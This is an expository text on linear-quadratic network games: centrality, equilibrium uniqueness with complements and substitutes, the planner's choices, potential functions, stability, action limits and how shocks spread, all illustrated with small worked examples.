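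In a directed network, the two rankings can be opposites. Bonacich discusses a hierarchy in which A has one subordinate, B, who has two subordinates, C and D. Suppose each person's hours respond only to those of their immediate superior, with weight 1.

| | Action, α = 0.4 | Influence, α = 0.4 | Action, α = 0.8 | Influence, α = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1.72 | 1 | 3.08 |
| B | 1.4 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 2.6 |
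| C and D, each | 1.56 | 1 | 2.44 | 1 |

A responds to nobody and works the least. C and D work the most, because they respond to B, who responds to A. Nobody responds to C or D. At α = 0.4, B has slightly more influence than A, because B has two direct subordinates. Above α = 0.5, A has more influence, because A also reaches C and D through B. Bonacich's scores for A and B also switch order at α = 0.5.

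Bonacich obtained those scores from row sums, whereas here they come from column sums, because the two matrices are transposes of each other. Bonacich's matrix has a 1 in A's row for each person A has power over, while G has a 1 in B's row for each person B responds to. To interpret such scores, a reader needs to know which way the arrows run as well as whether the author summed rows or columns.

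Influence measures the effect of changing a player's incentive. Removing a player from the network also destroys the chains that pass through them. The key player is the one whose removal lowers total action the most, and this need not be the player with the most influence.

### When everyone also competes with everyone

Criminals may learn from their friends but compete with all other criminals for the same loot. To cover such cases, Ballester and colleagues added a term in which every player's action lowers every other player's incentive by the same amount, γ per unit. With a common standalone incentive b and in the notation used here, their payoff is

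```
u_i = b x_i − x_i²/2 + α x_i Σ_j g_ij x_j − γ x_i (x_i/2 + Σ_{j≠i} x_j)
```

This form comes from a table of cross-effects, which measure how much each player's action changes every other player's marginal payoff. The parameter γ is the size of the most negative cross-effect, so adding γ to every cross-effect leaves no negative entries. The resulting table is αG.

Suppose firm 2 has research agreements with firms 1 and 3, and all three sell in the same market. The cross-effect is 0.3 between partners and −0.2 between firms 1 and 3, and each firm's marginal payoff falls by 1.2 per unit of its own action. Then γ = 0.2. Adding γ to the cross-effects gives 0.5 between partners and 0 between firms 1 and 3, so the network is the line with α = 0.5.

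Their Theorem 1 concerns a symmetric G and actions of zero or more. If αρ(G) < 1, the game has exactly one Nash equilibrium. Every player is active, and

```
x_i = b m_i / (1 + γM)
```

where m_i is player i's Katz–Bonacich centrality and M is the sum of all the centralities. A remark in the paper extends the result to directed networks.

The proof starts from the marginal payoff, which is b − x_i + α Σ_j g_ij x_j − γX, where X is the total of all actions. Competition enters only through X, so it lowers every player's incentive from b to b − γX. Given X, the players are in an ordinary network game with that incentive, and each chooses x_i = (b − γX)m_i. Summing over players gives X = (b − γX)M, so X = bM/(1 + γM), and substituting this back gives the formula for x_i.

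We still have to rule out equilibria in which some players choose zero. At least one player must be active, because b is positive. The active players form a smaller network whose spectral radius is no larger than that of G, so their actions are again b − γX times their centralities in that smaller network. An inactive player's marginal payoff is b − γX times a number that is at least 1. This marginal payoff cannot be positive, or the player would start to act, so b − γX cannot be positive either. But then the active players would choose zero or less, which is a contradiction.

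For the three firms, M = 10 and the total is 10/(1 + 0.2 × 10), or about 3.33. The firms choose 1, 1.33 and 1. Competition divides every action by three, so the shares stay at 30, 40 and 30 per cent.

The condition in Theorem 1 does not contain γ, so it can be stricter than necessary. With α = 0.8 and γ = 0.2, the condition fails, yet the three firms still have exactly one equilibrium, at about 1.88, 2.71 and 1.88. Competition dampens feedback that would otherwise grow without limit. For connected networks with weights of 0 and 1, Ballester and colleagues also give a simpler but stricter condition that uses only the number of players n and the number of links m: α√(2m + n − 1) < 1. For the line, it requires α below 0.41, whereas Theorem 1 requires only α below 0.71.

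Theorem 2 compares two symmetric games that both satisfy the eigenvalue condition. If at least one cross-effect is higher in the second game and none is lower, total activity is higher too. The proof shows that the gain equals the sum, over all ordered pairs of players, of the increase in their cross-effect times one player's new action times the other's old action, all divided by b. For example, in the line at α = 0.25 without competition, a new link between players 1 and 3 raises all actions to 2. The formula gives 2 × 0.25 × 2 × 1.43, or 1.43, which is the rise in the total from 4.57 to 6. At α = 0.5, the same link would raise αρ(G) to 1, and no equilibrium would exist.

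The total can rise even when some players do less. Suppose three players with b = 1 and γ = 0.2 start without any links, so each chooses 0.625. If players 1 and 2 form a link with α = 0.5, they both move to 1, and their higher actions lower player 3's best response to 0.5. The total rises from 1.875 to 2.5.

Total output can also rise while the sum of the centralities falls. If the cross-effect between firms 1 and 3 rises from −0.2 to −0.1, γ falls to 0.1, and we have to rebuild the network matrix from the new benchmark. The sum of the centralities then drops from 10 to about 6.1, while total output grows from 3.33 to 3.55. But as long as γ stays fixed, the two totals move together. *Structural Interventions in Networks* (2021) uses this to extend results about centrality to games with competition, and to a model by Currarini and colleagues in which neighbours are complements but players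 two links apart crowd each other out. The equilibrium of that model is a weighted sum of two Katz–Bonacich centralities.

### What a planner would choose

In the basic game with complements, a player who does more raises the payoffs of those who respond to them, but ignores this when choosing. A planner who wants the largest possible sum of payoffs takes it into account. In *Targeting in social networks with anonymized information*, Bloch and Shabayek derive the planner's first-order condition, b_i − x_i + α Σ_j (g_ij + g_ji)x_j = 0. The term with g_ij is the effect of others on player i, which i already considers, and the term with g_ji is player i's effect on the others. The planner's actions are therefore

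```
x = (I − α(G + G′))⁻¹ b
```

where G′ is G with rows and columns exchanged. If G is symmetric, G + G′ is 2G, and the planner chooses what the players themselves would choose if the interaction were twice as strong.

In the line at α = 0.25, the players choose about 1.43, 1.71 and 1.43, while the planner would choose 3, 4 and 3. The planner's choices would raise the payoff of each end player from about 1.02 to 1.5 and that of the middle player from about 1.47 to 2. They are not an equilibrium, because player 1's best response to player 2's 4 is 2 rather than 3, and cutting back raises player 1's payoff from 1.5 to 2. *Strategic Interactions in Science and Technology Networks* (2026) reports a similar result for a game in which each agent chooses one output in science and another in technology: a planner who maximises the sum of utilities chooses higher efforts than the agents do.

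The planner's problem has a finite solution only if α times the largest eigenvalue of G + G′ is below 1. For the line, α must be below about 0.35, half the limit for the players. At α = 0.5 the players have an equilibrium at 3, 4 and 3, but the planner has no best choice. If everyone chooses the same action t, the sum of payoffs is 3t + 0.5t², which grows without limit as t increases. This is a sign that the quadratic payoff cannot describe very large actions, since no real group could keep gaining forever by working more.

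Golub measures how much the players lose by acting separately. The price of anarchy is the highest possible ratio of the planner's total payoff to the equilibrium total, over all lists of positive incentives. For a symmetric network with equal costs, write ρ for the spectral radius of αG. If ρ is below 1/2, the price of anarchy is

```
(1 − ρ)² / (1 − 2ρ)
```

The derivation splits b into eigenvectors of αG. Along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ, the players multiply the incentives by 1/(1 − λ) and the planner multiplies them by 1/(1 − 2λ). The planner's total payoff is then (1 − λ)²/(1 − 2λ) times the equilibrium total. This ratio is highest at the largest eigenvalue, ρ. The planner can gain at most 1.25 per cent when ρ = 0.1, but can reach up to about three times the equilibrium total when ρ = 0.45. For the line at α = 0.25, the maximum ratio is 1.427. Equal incentives come close to it,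 with a planner's total of 5 and an equilibrium total of 3.51, a ratio of 1.424.

The formula can be very inaccurate for directed networks. The hierarchy of A, B, C and D contains no loops, so its spectral radius is zero and the formula gives a price of anarchy of 1, meaning no loss. But at α = 0.4 with equal incentives, the total payoff is 3.91 in equilibrium and 6.15 under the planner, who would choose about 4.23 for B and 2.69 for each of the others. The equilibrium exists at every α because no effect returns to its source, but the planner's problem has no finite solution once α exceeds about 0.58. Golub lists the price of anarchy without symmetry as an open question.

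The planner's choice also depends on who is connected to whom but not on the direction of the links, because reversing a link leaves G + G′ unchanged. If A responded to B instead of B responding to A, all three others would respond to B, and B would respond to nobody. B would then choose 1 in equilibrium, the lowest action in the group, but the planner would still choose 4.23 for B.

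## Substitutes, limits on actions and several equilibria

When actions are substitutes, the linear equations can give negative actions even if the interaction is weak enough for the sum over chains to converge. From here on, δ = −α measures the strength of substitution. In the line at δ = 0.6, the spectral radius of δG is 0.85 and the solution is 1.43, −0.71 and 1.43. Player 2 cannot work −0.71 hours. If actions must be zero or more, the best response becomes

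```
x_i = max(0, b_i − δ Σ_j g_ij x_j)
```

Replacing −0.71 with zero does not give an equilibrium, because players 1 and 3 chose 1.43 in response to a negative action. Once player 2 chooses 0, their best response is 1. The equilibrium is therefore the corner equilibrium (1, 0, 1). Player 2 stays at zero because the neighbours' actions lower player 2's incentive by 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, which exceeds the standalone incentive of 1.

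### Finding the active players

Let w_i = x_i − b_i + δ Σ_j g_ij x_j, which is player i's marginal payoff with the sign reversed. In equilibrium, every player satisfies

```
x_i ≥ 0,   w_i ≥ 0,   x_i w_i = 0
```

This is a linear complementarity problem. The last condition means that each player either has a marginal payoff of zero or chooses zero. If we knew which players were active, we could solve the linear equations for those players alone. But who is active depends on the actions, so we have to find both together.

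*Strategic Interaction and Networks* (Bramoullé, Kranton and D'Amours, 2014) gives a method that finds every equilibrium, except at a few special values of δ. For each set of players, the method assumes that only those players are active, solves their equations, and checks that their actions are positive and that nobody else wants to act. The table shows the results for the line at δ = 0.6, leaving out two cases that mirror others.

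| Assumed active | Actions | Check |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | 1.43, −0.71, 1.43 | Player 2's action is negative |
| 1 and 2 | 0.63, 0.63, 0 | Player 3 would choose 0.63 |
| 1 and 3 | 1, 0, 1 | Equilibrium |
| 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Player 3 would choose 1 |
| 2 | 0, 1, 0 | Players 1 and 3 would choose 0.4 |
| Nobody | 0, 0, 0 | Everyone would choose 1 |

For δ below 0.5, all three players are active. At δ = 0.4, they choose about 0.88, 0.29 and 0.88. For 0.5 ≤ δ < 1, the only equilibrium is (1, 0, 1). At δ = 1, (0, 1, 0) is also an equilibrium, because player 2's action then gives players 1 and 3 everything they would have provided for themselves.

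Thirty players have more than a billion possible active sets. No method that lists every equilibrium can always be fast, because the list can be very long. For example, ten separate three-player lines at δ = 1 have two equilibria each, so the 30 players together have 1,024.

### The potential function and the lowest eigenvalue

Bramoullé and colleagues turn the search for equilibria into a maximisation problem. They use a potential function, a concept that Monderer and Shapley introduced in 1996. It is a single function whose change equals each player's own payoff gain whenever that player alone changes action. For a symmetric G, it is

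```
φ(x) = Σ_i b_i x_i − ½ Σ_i x_i² − (δ/2) Σ_i Σ_j g_ij x_i x_j
     = b′x − ½ x′(I + δG)x
```

The survey by Bramoullé and Kranton has a plus sign before the double sum, but its matrix form is correct.

Suppose everyone in the line chooses 1 at δ = 0.4. Player 2's payoff is −0.3, and moving to the best response of 0.2 raises it to 0.02. The potential rises from 0.70 to 1.02, the same gain of 0.32. The potential differs from the sum of payoffs because it counts each link once, while the sum counts it twice. Players who each raise the potential may therefore lower the group's total payoff.

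The derivative of φ with respect to x_i is b_i − x_i − δ Σ_j g_ij x_j, which is player i's marginal payoff. The first-order conditions for maximising φ over non-negative actions are therefore the same as the equilibrium conditions above. If φ is strictly concave, only one list of actions can satisfy them. The matrix of second derivatives is −(I + δG), so φ is strictly concave when every eigenvalue of I + δG is positive. These eigenvalues are 1 + δλ, one for each eigenvalue λ of G. The smallest is 1 + δλ_min, and it is positive when

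```
|λ_min(G)| < 1/δ
```

An equilibrium always exists with substitutes. No player chooses more than their standalone incentive, so the best responses map a bounded box of actions continuously into itself, and Brouwer's fixed-point theorem applies. The inequality therefore guarantees exactly one equilibrium, whatever the standalone incentives are.

For the line, λ_min is −√2, so the condition holds for δ below 0.71. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, since the equilibrium is unique for every δ below 1. For this game, the earlier condition of Ballester and colleagues requires δ below 0.5 and guarantees that the equilibrium is unique and that everyone is active. Player 2 stops acting at exactly δ = 0.5.

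In a line of four players, the condition is exact. The lowest eigenvalue is about −1.618, so the threshold is about 0.618. At δ = 0.8 there are three equilibria. In the first, all four players are active, with actions 0.86, 0.17, 0.17 and 0.86. In the second, the actions are 1, 0, 0.56 and 0.56, and the third is the mirror image of the second. The condition is also exact, apart from the borderline case, when all players have the same standalone incentive and the same number of neighbours. At the borderline there can be a continuum of equilibria. For example, two neighbours with δ = 1 can divide a total of 1 between them in any way.

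The potential also shows how the total responds to a new link. When every b_i is 1, the value of φ at any equilibrium is half the sum of actions, so the equilibrium that maximises φ has the largest total. A new link or a higher δ cannot raise φ at any list of non-negative actions, and Bramoullé and colleagues conclude that the largest equilibrium total cannot rise either. Individual players can still do more. If players 1 and 3 form a link in the line at δ = 0.4, every action becomes 0.56. Player 2's action almost doubles, but the total falls from 2.06 to 1.67.

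### Which equilibria survive a small disturbance

When there are several equilibria, some may be stable, meaning that players return to them after a small disturbance. Bramoullé and colleagues assume that each player's action moves continuously towards the current best response. The potential φ rises during this adjustment, so an equilibrium is stable exactly when it is a strict local maximum of φ.

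At δ = 1, only (1, 0, 1) is stable of the line's two equilibria. Suppose players start at the other, (0, 1, 0), and player 2 drops to 0.9. Players 1 and 3 now each want to provide 0.1. Player 2 then wants only 0.8, so the others each want 0.2, and this continues until they reach (1, 0, 1). If they start at (1, 0, 1) and players 1 and 3 both drop to 0.9, their combined contribution of 1.8 is still more than player 2 needs, so player 2 stays at zero and the others go back to 1.

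The same reasoning gives a general test for stability. An inactive player whose neighbours contribute strictly more than b_i does not react to small changes, so only the links among active players matter. If this holds for every inactive player, the equilibrium is stable exactly when the lowest eigenvalue of the network of active players is smaller in absolute value than 1/δ. At (1, 0, 1) the active players are not linked, so the eigenvalue is 0 and the equilibrium is stable. The test does not apply at (0, 1, 0) with δ = 1, because players 1 and 3 are exactly at the threshold for becoming active.

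If |λ_min(G)| exceeds 1/δ for the whole network, an equilibrium in which everyone is active cannot be stable, so at least one player is inactive in every stable equilibrium. Economists often look only for equilibria in which identical players take the same action, but those equilibria may be unstable here.

Networks in which a player's neighbours have few links to one another are the most likely to cross this threshold. The number of links matters less than where they are. Bramoullé and colleagues compare two networks of six players in which every player has three links. In the first, the players form two groups of three, and each player is linked to everyone in the other group and nobody in their own. In the second, called a prism, the players form two triangles, and each player is also linked to one player in the other triangle. The lowest eigenvalue is −3 in the first network and −2 in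 the prism.

At δ = 0.4, both networks have an equilibrium in which everyone chooses about 0.45. If every member of one group in the two-group network raises their action by 0.01, each member of the other group cuts back by 3 × 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.012. The first group then responds by moving to 0.0144 above its original level, and the gap grows until one group chooses 1 and the other chooses 0. In the prism, two of each player's three neighbours are neighbours of each other. If the player cuts back, both want to do more, but each one's increase gives the other a reason to do less, and everyone eventually returns to about 0.45.

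The lowest eigenvalue measures this rebound because it is the smallest value of Σ_i Σ_j g_ij e_i e_j over all lists e whose squares sum to 1. A link lowers the sum if its two players have opposite signs in e and raises it if their signs match. The eigenvalue is therefore most negative when the players split into two groups with many links between the groups and few within them. Removing one suitably chosen link from the prism lowers the eigenvalue from −2 to about −2.22. Adding links can raise or lower it. Bramoullé and colleagues arranged 19 players in a circle and connected each to the nearest 2, 4, 6 and so on. The size of the eigenvalue peaked at 14 neighbours and fell to 1 when all the players were linked to each other.

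One of their applications concerns research by eight firms in two towns, where each firm can learn from its neighbours' results. Each town's four firms form a ring, and four more links give every firm three neighbours. If all four extra links run between the towns, the network's lowest eigenvalue is −3. If half of the firms instead get a link to the other town and the rest get another link within their own, the lowest eigenvalue is about −2.24. At δ = 0.4, every stable outcome in the first network has some firms doing no research. In the second network, every firm does research, about 0.45 each when b_i = 1.

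A second application is also about crime, where friends' actions are complements but all criminals compete. Six people belong to two separate groups of three friends. When the cost of crime is 0.75, everyone chooses a crime level of about 0.041 in the only equilibrium. When the cost rises to 0.875, equal behaviour is no longer stable. One group stops committing crime, and each member of the other commits slightly more than before, about 0.042. Total crime still falls by almost half.

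### Uniqueness without a potential

An exact potential exists only if the effect of j's action on i's marginal payoff equals the effect of i's action on j's. Networks in which influence runs mostly one way do not meet this requirement. Parise and Ozdaglar, in *A variational inequality framework for network games*, use a method that does not need it. Let F_i(x) be player i's marginal payoff with the sign reversed. An equilibrium is a feasible list x such that

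```
F(x)′(y − x) ≥ 0   for every feasible list y
```

This is a variational inequality. If y differs from x only in player i's action, it means that a small move from x_i towards y_i cannot raise i's payoff. When a potential exists, F is the derivative of φ with the sign reversed, so the inequality gives the first-order conditions for a maximum of φ.

Parise and Ozdaglar compare three measures of the network. The spectral norm is the largest factor by which G can increase the length of a list of numbers, where length is the square root of the sum of squares. When no weight is negative, the infinity norm is the largest row sum, so it gives the row test described earlier. The third measure is the absolute value of the lowest eigenvalue, which in their framework applies to substitutes on symmetric networks. The equilibrium of the quadratic game is unique if an applicable measure is below 1/|α|,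 so a smaller number in the table guarantees uniqueness for a wider range of α. All links in the table's networks have weight 1.

| Network | Spectral norm | Infinity norm | Size of lowest eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line of three | 1.41 | 2 | 1.41 |
| Four players, all connected | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Ring of four | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Three followers of one leader | 1.73 | 1 | Does not apply |
| One follower of three leaders | 1.73 | 3 | Does not apply |

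On symmetric networks, the absolute value of the lowest eigenvalue never exceeds the spectral norm, which never exceeds the infinity norm. The lowest eigenvalue is therefore the best measure to use for substitutes. It helps most in tightly knit groups and has no advantage over the spectral norm in bipartite networks such as the line or the ring of four. For complements on a symmetric network, the spectral norm is best.

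On directed networks, the choice between the spectral norm and the infinity norm depends on who responds to whom. The infinity norm does better when many players respond to a few others. In Parise and Ozdaglar's example with one trend-setter, the infinity norm guarantees uniqueness for interaction strengths up to 0.83, compared with 0.57 for the spectral norm. The spectral norm does better when one player responds to many.

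Bramoullé and colleagues use a 1965 theorem by Rosen to add a condition for directed networks. The lowest eigenvalue of (G + G′)/2 must be smaller in absolute value than 1/δ. For three followers of one leader, this allows δ up to 1.15, which is more than either norm allows. Even this limit is stricter than necessary, because the leader responds to nobody and chooses 1, which determines what the followers do at any δ.

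The measures also differ in whether they guarantee that players learn the equilibrium. If either norm is below 1/|α|, players who repeatedly choose best responses reach the equilibrium whether they adjust continuously, take turns or all move at once. The lowest-eigenvalue condition does not guarantee this when they all move at once. For example, it holds for three players who are all linked to one another with δ = 0.9, and the equilibrium is about 0.36 each. But if they all start at 0 and move at once, they alternate between 1 and 0 forever. If they take turns, each move raises the potential and they reach the equilibrium. On directed networks without a potential, players who take turns can also fail to reach the equilibrium unless one of the norms is small enough.

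Melo's *A Variational Approach to Network Games* (2018) extends the lowest-eigenvalue condition to general payoffs by comparing the eigenvalue with the curvature of the payoffs and the strength of interaction. The approach relies on strong monotonicity, which in the quadratic game means that the symmetric part of I + δG has only positive eigenvalues. Parise and Ozdaglar give a counterexample, with players who differ in how sensitive they are to their neighbours, in which the eigenvalue condition holds but strong monotonicity fails. They use a weaker property to prove that the equilibrium is still unique.

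### Upper limits under complements

With complements, limits on actions can create an equilibrium where there was none, as in the line at α = 0.8. If nobody can work more than 10 hours, the players settle at 9, 10 and 9 hours. Player 2 would like to work 15.4 hours but stops at 10, and each of the others responds by working 1 + 0.8 × 10 = 9 hours.

*Network Games under Strategic Complementarities* shows that the equilibrium is unique when best responses are linear up to a limit on actions, however strong the interaction is. The published version (Belhaj, Bramoullé and Deroïan, 2014) extends this result to all concave best responses and some non-concave ones.

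In the linear case, there is at most one equilibrium if every b_i is positive. Suppose there were two, and some player did less in the second than in the first. The player whose action falls by the largest proportion drops to some fraction t of its former level, so every neighbour's action is at least t times what it was. But the player's standalone incentive is unchanged and positive, so their best response is more than t times its former level, which is a contradiction. Without positive b_i, there can be more than one equilibrium. For example, if every b_i is 0 in the line at α = 0.8, both (0, 0, 0) and (8, 10, 8) are equilibria.

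Repeated best responses also lead players to this equilibrium. Their actions can only rise if they all start at zero, and can only fall if they all start at the upper limit. Both sequences converge to the unique equilibrium, and so does a sequence from any other starting point, because it stays between them.

Once limits bind, a more central player can choose a lower action than a less central one. Suppose nine people each respond only to a hub, and the hub responds to all nine. In a separate group of three, each person responds to the other two. Let every b_i be 1 and α = 0.3. Without a limit, each of the nine chooses 6.84 and each of the three chooses 2.5. With a limit of 4, the hub chooses 4 and each of the nine drops to 2.2, while the three stay at 2.5. The nine are highly central because the hub responds to them, but the hub cannot raise its action above 4. A player held at a limit also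 does not pass on small shocks.

Bramoullé and Kranton show that two players' actions can still be ranked if the players have equal standalone incentives and player j has all of player i's links and some more. Player j then does at least as much as i under complements and, provided that δg_ij is below 1 for every pair, at most as much under substitutes.

The centrality formula still works for the players who are not at a limit. Passacantando and Raciti, in *Some properties of a class of Network Games*, divide the players into a group K, who sit at their upper limits L_K, and a group U, who are strictly between their limits. In the notation used here, the actions of group U are

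```
x_U = (I − αG_U)⁻¹ (b_U + αG_UK L_K)
```

G_U contains the links within U, and G_UK contains the weights with which members of U respond to members of K. The players at their limits add a fixed amount to the incentives of the others, and these larger incentives spread through the smaller network as they would in a game without limits. In the line at α = 0.8, players 1 and 3 have no link to each other, so the formula gives 1 + 0.8 × 10 = 9 for each.

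Passacantando and Raciti give an example with five players, complements and a limit of 1 on each action. Without the limit, two players would choose 1.37 and the other three 0.95. With it, the two choose 1 and the three choose 0.80, even though their actions were already below the limit. A planner would have all five choose 1. In a version with substitutes, the two choose 0.74 and the three 0.11 in equilibrium, while the planner would choose 0.80 and 0. Here the planner raises some actions and lowers others, whereas with complements the planner never lowers any action if the interaction is weak enough.

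Their other formula expresses a game with substitutes through one with complements. When no limit binds and the sum over chains converges, it reduces to

```
x = (I − δG)(I − δ²G²)⁻¹ b
```

The inverse on the right adds up only chains with an even number of links, which have positive weight. In the line at δ = 0.4, this sum is 1.47 for every player. Subtracting 0.4 times each player's neighbours' total then gives 0.88, 0.29 and 0.88.

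### Approximate potentials for asymmetric networks

*Asymmetric Network Games* (Rokade, Jain and colleagues, 2025) applies the potential function to directed networks and bounds its error. The function is the φ above with −δ written as α, but G no longer has to be symmetric. Whenever one player changes action, the change in φ differs from that player's payoff gain by at most η. The paper calls this bound α and the function an α-potential, but we write η to avoid confusion with the interaction strength.

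We can find η by comparing the two changes. If player i's action rises by Δ, the interaction term in i's payoff changes by αΔ Σ_j g_ij x_j. In φ, the corresponding change is (α/2)Δ Σ_j (g_ij + g_ji)x_j, because φ treats each link as the average of its two directions. The difference is (α/2)Δ Σ_j (g_ij − g_ji)x_j. If no action exceeds a in absolute value and no player can move by more than d, the error is at most

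```
η = (a d |α| / 2) × max_i Σ_j |g_ij − g_ji|
```

The error bound grows in proportion to the asymmetry of the player whose links are least reciprocal. It also depends on the range of possible actions, so the method requires both a lower and an upper limit on actions.

Any maximum of φ is an approximate equilibrium in which nobody can gain more than η by changing action. Rokade and colleagues also study two learning rules. Under the first, players take turns and switch to a best response only if they would gain more than η + ε, where ε is a small positive number. Each switch raises φ by at least ε, and φ cannot rise forever, so the players stop after a finite number of switches, when nobody can gain more than η + ε. Under the second, all players move at once in the direction that raises their own payoff, unless their marginal payoff is already small. With small enough steps, they reach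 a point where nobody can gain more than 2η. Neither result implies that the actions are close to those of an exact equilibrium.

How useful this is depends on the size of η relative to the payoffs. In the line at δ = 0.4 with actions between 0 and 1, reducing the weight that player 1 puts on player 2 from 1 to 1 − s gives η = 0.2s. So η is 0.02 when s = 0.1, and 0.2 when player 1 ignores player 2 completely (s = 1). In the symmetric line, the equilibrium payoffs are about 0.39 for each end player and 0.04 for player 2, so an allowance of 0.2 would let player 2 choose almost any action.

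The approach works best in large groups whose relationships are almost mutual. In a network of N players with α = 1 and actions between −1 and 1, η shrinks towards zero as N grows if every player is linked to every other and the weights differ from 1 by at most 1/N². Both norms grow without bound, so the conditions from the variational-inequality framework fail.

Rokade and colleagues simulated 100 networks of 100 players, with weights close to 1 or −1 and an average η of 0.000078. Both of their learning rules settled within 10,000 rounds every time. Ordinary best responses, with players moving in turn, settled in 89 per cent of the networks, and ordinary gradient steps in 95 per cent. The new rules did better partly because they let players stop when the remaining gain is small.

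Their results for random directed networks are narrow. They show that η becomes small when each possible link exists with a probability below 1/N^r or above 1 − 1/N^r, for some r greater than 2, but large networks of this kind are almost always either empty or complete. If each directed link instead exists with probability one half, each player in a network of 100 has about 50 links that run in only one direction. With the same payoffs and action range, η is then at least about 50, and it grows with the number of players.

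## How a shock to one player reaches the others

A shock ε_j changes player j's standalone incentive, as when an illness makes studying harder or a subsidy makes production cheaper. When no limit on actions binds, the equilibrium is x = L(b + ε). Differentiating with respect to ε_j gives

```
∂x_i/∂ε_j = l_ij
```

so column j of L lists everyone's response to a unit shock to player j. Because the equation is linear, these responses are exact for a shock of any size until some action reaches a limit.

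Acemoglu and colleagues instead calculate how each player responds to a shock by differentiating the best-response equations. If d_i is player i's response to a unit shock to player j, then d_i = α Σ_k g_ik d_k for every player except j, whose equation has an extra 1 on the right-hand side. These are the equilibrium equations of a game in which only player j has a standalone incentive. The method also works for non-linear best responses, but then only for small shocks.

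### Following a shock round by round

Suppose player 1's incentive rises by 1 in the line at α = 0.5.

| Round | Change in this round | Change so far |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 | 0, 0.5, 0 | 1, 0.5, 0 |
| 2 | 0.25, 0, 0.25 | 1.25, 0.5, 0.25 |
| 3 | 0, 0.25, 0 | 1.25, 0.75, 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.125, 0, 0.125 | 1.375, 0.75, 0.375 |
| Limit | | 1.5, 1, 0.5 |

Player 1 first raises its action by one unit, and player 2 responds by raising its own by half a unit. Players 1 and 3 then each respond to player 2, and so on. The changes halve every two rounds and add up to (1.5, 1, 0.5), the first column of L. A shock of 1 to player 1 therefore raises total activity by 3. The same shock to player 2 would raise the three players' actions by 1, 2 and 1.

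Player 1's extra half unit is feedback from player 2. If player 1 did not respond to player 2, player 1 would rise by only 1, player 2 by about 0.67 and player 3 by about 0.33.

### Substitutes and alternating signs

With substitutes, the change in action reverses direction at each step along a chain. When one player does more, the next does less, which gives the following player a reason to do more. In a line of five players with δ = 0.4 and b_i = 1, for example, a shock of 0.1 to the player at one end changes the five actions by about 0.125, −0.062, 0.031, −0.015 and 0.006.

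The signs follow this pattern because, for any two players in a line, either every chain between them has an even number of steps or every chain has an odd number. Bramoullé and Kranton point out that this is true only of bipartite networks, where the players form two sets and every link runs between the sets. In such a network, a positive shock raises actions in the shocked player's own set and lowers them in the other.

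In other networks, chains of different lengths can have opposing effects. Suppose a link of weight 0.4 joins players 1 and 3 in the three-player line, again with δ = 0.4. A rise in player 1's action now lowers player 3's incentive directly and raises it through player 2. The two effects cancel exactly, so a small shock to player 1 doesn't change player 3's action. Such exact cancellation is a coincidence; Bramoullé and Kranton note that in a connected network without limits, a shock to any player affects every other player for almost every value of δ.

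### Strengthening a link

A change in the network works much like a shock. Suppose player i puts more weight on player j, so that g_ij rises by a small amount Δ. At the old actions, player i's best response rises by αΔx_j, which is what a shock of that size to player i would do. The change then spreads from player i in the usual way:

```
∂x/∂g_ij = α x_j × (column i of L)
```

In the line at α = 0.5, player 2 chooses 4. If player 1's weight on player 2 rises from 1 to 1.1, the formula gives increases of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 in the actions of players 1, 2 and 3. The exact increases are larger, at 0.316, 0.211 and 0.105, because player 1's extra weight also applies to the increase in player 2's action.

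For a larger change, we replace x_j with its new value, x_j/(1 − αΔl_ji), so the exact response is αΔx_j/(1 − αΔl_ji) times column i of L. In the example, the denominator reaches zero at Δ = 2, where the spectral radius of αG also reaches 1.

If two players put more weight on each other, the change acts like a shock to each of them. With substitutes, a stronger link acts like a negative shock. At δ = 0.4, if player 1 puts more weight on player 2, player 1 does less, player 2 does more and player 3 does less.

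### Patterns of shocks

Several players may receive shocks at the same time. When G is symmetric, some patterns of shocks keep their shape as they spread. If the list of shocks is an eigenvector e with eigenvalue λ, each round multiplies it by αλ, and the full response is

```
(1 + αλ + α²λ² + …) e = e / (1 − αλ)
```

Any other list is a sum of eigenvectors, so we can multiply each part separately and add the results. For a shock to player 1 in the line at α = 0.5, the calculation is:

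| Part of the shock | Multiplier | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 × (1, √2, 1) | 3.41 | 0.85, 1.21, 0.85 |
| 0.5 × (1, 0, −1) | 1 | 0.5, 0, −0.5 |
| 0.25 × (1, −√2, 1) | 0.59 | 0.15, −0.21, 0.15 |
| Sum: (1, 0, 0) | | 1.5, 1, 0.5 |

Shocks reinforce one another when they push everyone in the same direction, and partly cancel when they push neighbours in opposite directions. If player 1 gains what player 3 loses, player 2 has no reason to change their action, and the shocks don't spread any further.

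With substitutes, the order is reversed. At δ = 0.4, the multipliers are about 0.64, 1 and 2.30, so the line now amplifies shocks that move neighbours' incentives in opposite directions. Adding 0.1 to everyone's incentive raises the players' actions by 0.09, 0.03 and 0.09. If player 2's shock is −0.1 and the others stay at 0.1, the actions change by 0.21, −0.26 and 0.21. A planner with a limited budget can use these differences to choose whom to target.

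The eigenvalues are less informative about directed networks. In the earlier hierarchy, where B responds to A, and C and D respond to B, every eigenvalue is zero. This would suggest multipliers of 1, but a shock to A still reaches B, C and D.

### When a limit stops a shock

Now suppose that player 2 in the line at α = 0.5 cannot raise its action above its current level of 4. After a shock of 1 to player 1, player 2 would like to do more but cannot. Player 1 therefore gets no feedback and moves from 3 to 4, while player 3 stays at 3. The total rises by 1, compared with 3 without the cap. A shock of −1 still spreads in full, lowering the actions of players 1, 2 and 3 by 1.5, 1 and 0.5, because the cap doesn't prevent player 2 from doing less.

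If the limit were 3.9, small negative shocks would also stop at player 2. Player 2 would want to choose 3.95, so player 1's incentive would have to fall by more than 0.1 before player 2 chose less than 3.9. Bramoullé and Kranton call such a player "strictly constrained".

When actions are complements, a positive shock to player j affects player i exactly when both are unconstrained and a path of unconstrained players connects them. The size of the effect is the corresponding entry of a Leontief matrix that includes only the unconstrained players and the links among them.

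In one example, there are two groups of four players. Players are linked to everyone in their own group, and a single link joins the groups. With α = 0.25 and no limits on activity, a unit shock to a player with no link to the other group raises total activity by 5.33, of which about 0.95 is in the other group. If nobody can choose more than 6, the two players who connect the groups stay at 6. A shock of 0.5 to the same player then raises the total by 1 rather than 2.67, and only the three unconstrained players in the first group respond. Higher standalone incentives push more players to their limits, so shocks reach fewer players and have smaller effects.

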